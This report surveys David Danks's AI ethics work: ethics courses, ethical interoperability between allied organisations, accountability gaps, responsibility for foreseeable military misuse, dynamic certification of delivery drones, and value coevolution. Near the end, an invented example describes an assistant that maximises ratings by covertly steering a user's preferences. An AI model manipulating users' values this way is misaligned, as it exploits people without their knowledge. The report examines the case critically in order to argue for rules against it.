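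Alex London, Danks's co-author on the taxonomy of bias, later taught a case-study version of the core course. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI, Society, and Humanity* describes that version as significantly revised, so it is a poor guide to what Danks taught. Danks also lists two Carnegie Mellon graduate seminars in his curriculum vitae, one on the ethics and policy of AI in spring 2019 and one on the ethics and policy of data analytics in spring 2021.

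Liberal Education's *R. U. Robot Ready?* (2019) describes an undergraduate AI major at Carnegie Mellon that included modules on ethical practice in its technical courses, in addition to separate ethics courses. The modules fit Danks's argument better than a separate course does, because a student who studies fairness only in a philosophy class could easily conclude that it is someone else's subject, or something to add once the programming is finished. But a short module leaves little time for the theory needed to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, and its instructor may have no training in ethics.

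At UC San Diego, Danks taught an undergraduate philosophy course, described in *Data Ethics (PHIL 174)* (Danks, 2023), and several courses for data scientists. The fullest account of their content is *DSC 291* (Danks and Geiger, 2021), a draft syllabus for a graduate course in winter 2022. Danks taught that course with Stuart Geiger, who works in communication and data science. After an introduction to the methods of ethics and social science, it covers power, fairness, justice, privacy, explainability and trust. Under fairness, students learn the statistical measures and then how to ground a technical choice in a substantive theory, a step Danks and London had left open in 2017.

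The last topic is the hardest to turn into a checklist. Students consider how to find the right questions in a real case, including how to tell whether privacy is relevant, and how to involve the people a design affects. The Seattle checklist had fixed headings, so it gave little help with problems that fell outside them. Students on the course also had to learn to judge whether a particular data science project is permissible, which includes whether the system should be built at all.

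Danks taught a course on fairness and ethics, *DSC 267R*, for UC San Diego's online master's degree. The university describes its subject as the "inevitable" ethical questions "that arise in all stages of data science", yet the course is an elective. The Carnegie Mellon minor was also optional, so the students least inclined to think about ethics could avoid both, just as the unconvinced staff stayed away in Seattle.

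In *Sharing my Reflections on the courses I took*, aakash2016, a student who took Danks's course in autumn 2024, writes that people often take datasets from the web without considering the ethical implications. The course taught the student the importance of asking how companies may use their data and who is responsible for an algorithm's decisions. The student did not find the concepts difficult, but there were many to remember, and the assignments helped by making students apply them. This is a favourable report from one person who chose to write about the course. It suggests that the student learned to ask the right kind of questions, but it doesn't show whether those questions changed any later project.

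The syllabus and course descriptions list aims but do not report results. A fair test would give the same design task to students who had taken the course and to similar students who had not. The task could contain a flaw in its problem specification, such as a request to rank clinicians by patients per hour, without any hint that ethics was involved. Researchers could count how many students in each group noticed the flaw, then repeat the exercise a year or two later. They would need to assign places at random or make the course compulsory for one group, because students who choose an ethics course may already be better at spotting such flaws.

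### From 1,000 people to 100,000

Danks's curriculum vitae lists a project on algorithmic bias in the real world, which the Office of Naval Research funded with about $303,000 from 2022 to 2024. He sat on the National Academies committee on responsible computing research from 2020 to 2022, and its report, *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, came out in 2022.

In the keynote, Danks estimated that the field has perhaps 1,000 people who can build trustworthy AI and needs 100,000. Training the other 99,000 would take 1,100 classes the size of his 2019 Carnegie Mellon course, even if every student qualified after a single course. Danks did not explain in the reported remarks how he arrived at either number, so both are best treated as rough.

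He was counting people who could build such a system for any purpose, which is a very high standard. Few developers will ever have to build a weapon, a hospital scheduler and a loan model, and someone who works only on hospital data can learn the problems that recur there. Many more than 100,000 people probably need that narrower skill, since every analyst who is asked for a performance figure could question it. Universities could teach much of it in the technical courses those analysts already have to take, which would include students with no prior interest in ethics.

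## Values that conflict, cross organisations and change, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 Danks has written about problems that remain even when developers think about ethics early. For example, a well-trained developer can question a system's purpose only if she is there when somebody decides it. Often she isn't, because her employer bought the system from another company or borrowed it from an ally. Its makers may have worked carefully from the start, but with values her employer does not share.

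### Systems that pass between organisations

Danks first worked on the problem with Daniel Trusilo, with whom he has since written about AI in armed conflict. They use the term *ethical interoperability* for the ability of organisations with different ethical principles to share or jointly use AI systems without breaching their own principles. Two allied armies with compatible radios, for example, might still be unable to share an AI system without one of them breaching its principles.

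Their clearest example comes from a U.S. Army exercise in 2020. AI that analysed satellite images for American intelligence agencies was linked to artillery units, which could receive targeting data in under 20 seconds. The Defense Department's principles require AI to be "governable", meaning that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The intelligence agencies' principles had no such requirement. They stressed responsibility and accountability, which an agency could satisfy by establishing how reliable its image analysis was. But the Army was using that analysis to decide where to fire, so the Defense Department's principles required it to have a way to disconnect the system. The Army may have had one, and both sets of principles were only months old, so the case shows only how a breach could happen.

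A technical description from the owner would not solve this for the user, because test scores do not show whether a soldier can disconnect the software. That depends on how the Army has set it up. Even a description of the whole arrangement would omit the system's history, and the Defense Department also requires testing throughout a system's life. A record of every decision from the first idea onwards would probably be enough, but no intelligence agency would hand one over. If values enter at every stage, as Danks's lifecycle argument holds, nobody can fully check them by inspecting the finished product.

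Danks and Trusilo propose that partners agree in advance on systems, uses and settings that are very unlikely to breach anyone's principles. The owner of a system would then certify that it falls within what they agreed. Such a system can still be dangerous. For example, the Aegis system, which helps defend warships, supports life-or-death decisions, but its users understand and control it well enough that several allies could accept it. Software that recommends employees for promotion is less dangerous but may breach many organisations' principles, because it can be biased and opaque.

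The obvious weakness is that the owner certifies its own system. Danks and Trusilo reply that the owner will already have done most of the work for its internal review, and that an ally who lies risks a valuable relationship. This is plausible for allies but less so when a small company with no power to negotiate rents AI from Microsoft. For such cases they suggest that professional societies and trade associations define the zones. Even then, the zones would exclude controversial systems, where partners need the most help.

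In the keynote that UC San Diego reported, Danks warned against "ethical outsourcing", in which an organisation gets another with looser rules to do what its own rules forbid. He summarised the excuse as "I'm not allowed to do that, but someone in another country can." Ethical outsourcing can also happen by accident. A college that buys software to predict dropouts accepts the vendor's decision to predict which students are at risk rather than which would benefit from support, perhaps without knowing that anyone made that decision.

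### Gaps within a project

When several teams work on the same project, it can also happen that none of them takes responsibility. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development*, consider a project in which separate teams build the model, test it and protect it from attack. If the system discriminates, the testers can say they did not build it, and the builders can say their job was only to deliver a working model.

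Following a standard framework may not help. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These do not match how companies divide the work, so each group can assume that a task belongs to someone else. Swaminathan and Danks recommend a *joint accountability agreement*, in which the groups settle their ethical duties beforehand. It would cover standards, monitoring, liability and what happens when the partnership ends.

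They admit that this requires trust, which competitors may not have. Their example also has a gap, because none of the three groups chooses the problem. The builders work to an agreed specification. Unless whoever commissioned the system also signs the agreement, it will leave out the choice of problem, which Danks thinks comes first.

### Uses the developer did not intend

A joint agreement is easiest to write when everyone knows what the system is for, but many AI models are used for purposes their developers never had in mind. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) consider what developers of civilian AI owe to people who are harmed when others use it in a conflict.

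In their view, developers are responsible for uses that were *reasonably foreseeable*, even if the developers neither intended nor thought of them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about what will happen. But if a machine kills a stranger whenever a certain man takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and he knows nothing about the machine, he is not to blame for the deaths.

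Trusilo and Danks think use in conflict is foreseeable for almost all civilian AI. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a public language model from EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. Researchers at a drug company showed in 2022 that their model could design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

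Developers can reduce their responsibility, or even remove it, by taking three steps:

- *Capability testing.* They compare how well novices and experts, such as college students and military commanders, can plan an operation with the system. This helps them estimate how much it adds to an untrained person's abilities.
- *Watermarking.* They hide identifying marks in the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and in its outputs, so that investigators can trace misuse.
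- *Monitoring and reporting.* They watch for use in conflicts and share what they find through a clearinghouse that the government runs.

Trusilo and Danks imagine a company that finds its watermark in election disinformation and then modifies its model or restricts access. Neither step would stop people who had already downloaded an open model like EleutherAI's. They also dismiss privacy objections to monitoring because companies already profit from users' data, but that existing intrusion does not justify the monitoring.

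A more basic difficulty is that if nearly every AI system could foreseeably be used in a war, foreseeability does little to distinguish one developer's responsibility from another's. The probability and severity of the harm must matter too. Trusilo and Danks leave a precise standard of reasonableness to later work. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why a technology's harmless uses should excuse its provider for the harmful ones, and identify six factors that make the excuse more or less persuasive. Such factors can separate cases that foreseeability alone treats alike. Trusilo and Danks have since presented their argument to a computing readership in *Multi-Use AI and Moral Responsibility* (2026), published in *Communications of the ACM*.

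### Approval that can change

No one can predict everything that will happen once a system starts learning from its surroundings or people use it somewhere new. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023), Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and colleagues propose that regulators replace a single yes-or-no decision with *dynamic certification*. A regulator would approve a particular use in a particular context, such as delivering parcels by drone in a suburb, and revise that approval as evidence comes in. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it approves a drug for a narrow use and later extends the approval.

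The process works roughly as follows:

1. Developers describe the system's parts, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it must cope with.
2. In *early-phase testing*, they check the parts in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of the system. Changes are cheapest at this point, sometimes because nobody has built anything yet.
3. In *transitional testing*, they try the system in controlled but realistic places, such as an industrial park. They deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
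4. In *confirmatory testing*, people use it in the approved contexts under close monitoring. Testers check its reliability and whether its idea of success matches that of its users.
5. Whenever the results contradict the model, developers return to an earlier stage, and the regulator can change the approved uses and contexts.

In the article's main example, a drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same area. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it lands where it is, and it must not land on the robot. At each step, the drone has a chance *p*₁ of losing its connection and a chance *p*₂ of regaining a lost one. At first the developers know little about either, so they might assume the two are equal. The model then predicts the drone will complete its delivery without an accident at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that *p*₁ and *p*₂ differ, the developers recalculate.

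The regulator might then approve the drone only where *p*₁ is no higher than 15%. On a hypothetical trip of ten steps, the drone has an 82% chance of keeping its connection throughout if *p*₁ is 2% (0.98¹⁰), but only a 20% chance if *p*₁ is 15% (0.85¹⁰). Buildings block signals, so a drone that qualifies in the suburbs may not qualify in the city. Its designers could give it a better radio, or the city could add signal towers. The designers could also have it land only on rooftops, away from the robot, although it might then wait there for a very long time.

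Dynamic certification avoids the main fault of an after-the-fact review because it covers design as well as deployment. But the mathematics cannot determine whether 93% is good enough. Bakirtzis and his co-authors acknowledge that formal models do not show how to translate values and acceptable risks into numbers. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, since people in a drug trial, unlike pedestrians under a drone, normally consent to take part.

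*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024; published as a book chapter in 2025) is a follow-up by a partly different team that also included Danks. It pays more attention to law and institutions, and spells out that regulators should restrict or revoke permission if performance gets worse or new risks appear. A drone that starts with daytime flights in the countryside could earn permission to fly at night or over towns, then lose it. The chapter also distinguishes requirements that come from the surrounding society, the particular use and the system itself. Customers may want a delivery robot to be fast, while the people on a crowded pavement need it to be slow. Designers should look for such conflicts before they build the robot.

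According to the chapter, regulators would need better ways to measure uncertainty, represent the relevant features of a context, and tell whether a system implements a value properly. Without them, dynamic certification could become a "mere regulatory checklist". Dynamic certification also suits a delivery drone better than a general-purpose language model, which has too many uses for regulators to approve one by one.

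### The speed limit and the engineer's job

Tests can show how safely a self-driving car travels at different speeds on a street where most drivers exceed the speed limit, but not whether safety should take priority over the law. Danks returned to this example in February 2026, telling The Cavalier Daily that keeping to the limit means "deliberately making something that's less safe", which also seems wrong. "You can't have both," he said. A company that thinks about the conflict early has more time to choose, but it still has to give something up.

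Danks said that engineers at a company like Waymo understand that the choice has an ethical side, but tell him that dealing with it is not their job and that nobody taught them how. Some companies have ethics teams, but these are often disconnected from the software engineers. In 2018 he had instead blamed a belief in neutrality. Engineers who already see the ethical question need training and someone with the authority to answer it.

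A programmer should not decide alone whether self-driving cars may break the speed limit, because the decision affects everyone on the road. A city has options that a car company lacks, such as raising the limit or enforcing it.

Danks taught Data Ethics to data science students at Virginia in spring 2026. He wants them to ask who benefits from a technology, where its data came from and what data might be missing. He planned to teach one course in data science and one in philosophy each semester from the autumn. He also intended to continue his research group, the Data Intelligence Values Ethics Research Lab, at Virginia.

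### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

In the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, an April 2026 interview, Danks described a radiologist who must sign every diagnosis an AI makes but has no time to check it. If a diagnosis is wrong, she takes the blame. A hospital that works this way always has someone to hold accountable, he said, but only by making people "the perpetual scapegoats".

He would rather have the companies that build AI systems bear some of the liability, under the product liability laws that nearly every country already has. Companies could negotiate in their contracts who carries it. But he thinks liability will not be enough, because AI systems increasingly act in surprising ways without direct prompting. In an earlier interview with UC San Diego, he said that people remain the most autonomous beings on the planet but that AI is "approaching real agency". He suggested in April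 that AI systems might need some form of legal personhood, as corporations have, so that they could carry insurance or own property that a court could seize. He expects self-driving cars and household robots to force a decision on this within five to ten years.

Danks had considered the moral side of this in September 2024, in an article with Mike Kirby about medieval theology that borrows the theologians' distinction between intellect and will. If developers write down how a self-driving taxi should behave at a crosswalk, its behaviour there comes from its "intellect" and the developers are responsible. If the taxi comes to an oddly painted crosswalk and does something they did not plan, the choice comes from its "will" and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby do not fully agree about what should follow from this, including whether the taxi company should be liable.

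This is hard to reconcile with the argument about foreseeability. A developer can foresee that some crosswalks will have unusual markings, even if she cannot predict exactly what the taxi will do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, similarly argues that developers should not escape responsibility just because the exact path to an injury was novel. Danks could reply that the taxi and its developers share responsibility, but then legal personhood should add to the company's liability, not replace it. If a taxi with $1 million of insurance causes $3 million of harm, its victims will be $2 million short unless somebody else has to pay.

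### When AI changes what people value

AI systems may also change the values that all these proposals say they should respect. On 1 October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science announced in *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026) that Danks would receive $1 million over three years to study *value coevolution*, the process in which people shape the values of AI systems while those systems change what people value. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, chose him as one of six senior fellows that year.

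According to the project description quoted in *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows* (Weinberg, 2026), AI will probably change people's values, as earlier technologies did, and AI systems also learn from people and adapt to them. Danks aims to explain this two-way influence and produce practical guidance for designing and governing AI. The project has no results yet.

The speed limit shows how such a process might work. If most cars on the street drive themselves at 25 miles per hour, the drivers behind them will slow down too, and may eventually consider 45 reckless. If companies set their cars to 40 instead, speeding may come to seem normal. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which values shape behaviour and behaviour in turn shapes values. A survey taken years later could find that the public approved of whichever speed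 the designers had picked.

Designers could respond by locking in the values people hold at the start, following those values as they change, or setting rules for how they may change. The comparison that follows is this report's analysis, not a position Danks has taken.

In an invented example, an assistant helps a woman who loves cooking for her friends. If it helps her plan dinners, she rates her evenings 7 out of 10. If it gradually steers her towards takeaways and television, she loses interest in cooking and rates her evenings 9, although by her old values she would have rated them 3. A system that adapts to her values as they change and maximises her satisfaction will choose takeaways, because they lead to the higher rating. This will happen even if nobody intends it, as long as training rewards high ratings and people with simpler wants are easier to satisfy.

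Holding her original values fixed avoids the problem, since 7 is more than 3. But suppose a man despises the immigrants next door until an assistant helps him learn their language and he befriends them. His new life might also score 3 by his old values and 9 by his new ones. A system tied to his old values would never have helped him change. Hagendorff and Danks's worry about models that keep outdated norms applies here too.

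The scores in the two cases are identical, so any acceptable policy must depend on how the change came about. *Rules for change* are the most promising of the three responses because they can treat the two cases differently. The man knew what he was learning and could have stopped, whereas the woman did not know that the assistant was steering her. A rule could forbid companies to train systems to alter what users want without the users' knowledge, and require an easy way for users to stop. Someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and AI may change that person's values as well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the broader point that laws and norms evolve along with people and AI.

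Researchers can use simulations to explore these dynamics, but not to choose between the responses. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population in which every person has an AI assistant. Other people, the environment and the assistants all influence each person's values, and occasional shocks change them suddenly. In the model, each environment is assumed to have an optimal set of values, the one that should produce the most utility. This assumption lets researchers measure how far a population has strayed from the optimum, but in the woman's case, people would dispute whether she was better off cooking.

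*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop between human thinking, data quality and the ability of AI models. In its simulation, heavier reliance on AI can push the whole system into a worse, less diverse state. The paper studies knowledge, but values could lose diversity in a similar way. If millions of people each made a small, informed change in the same direction, the overall shift would not break any rule about individual consent.

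Coevolution also creates a problem for dynamic certification. Confirmatory testing checks for mismatches between a system's values and those of its users. A mismatch may disappear after a year because the developers improved the system or because the users got used to it, and either would count as success. Danks told The Cavalier Daily that he wants the industry to make products "that fit us, rather than making us fit the products". To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what people valued before they started using a system, and to compare them with similar people who never used it.
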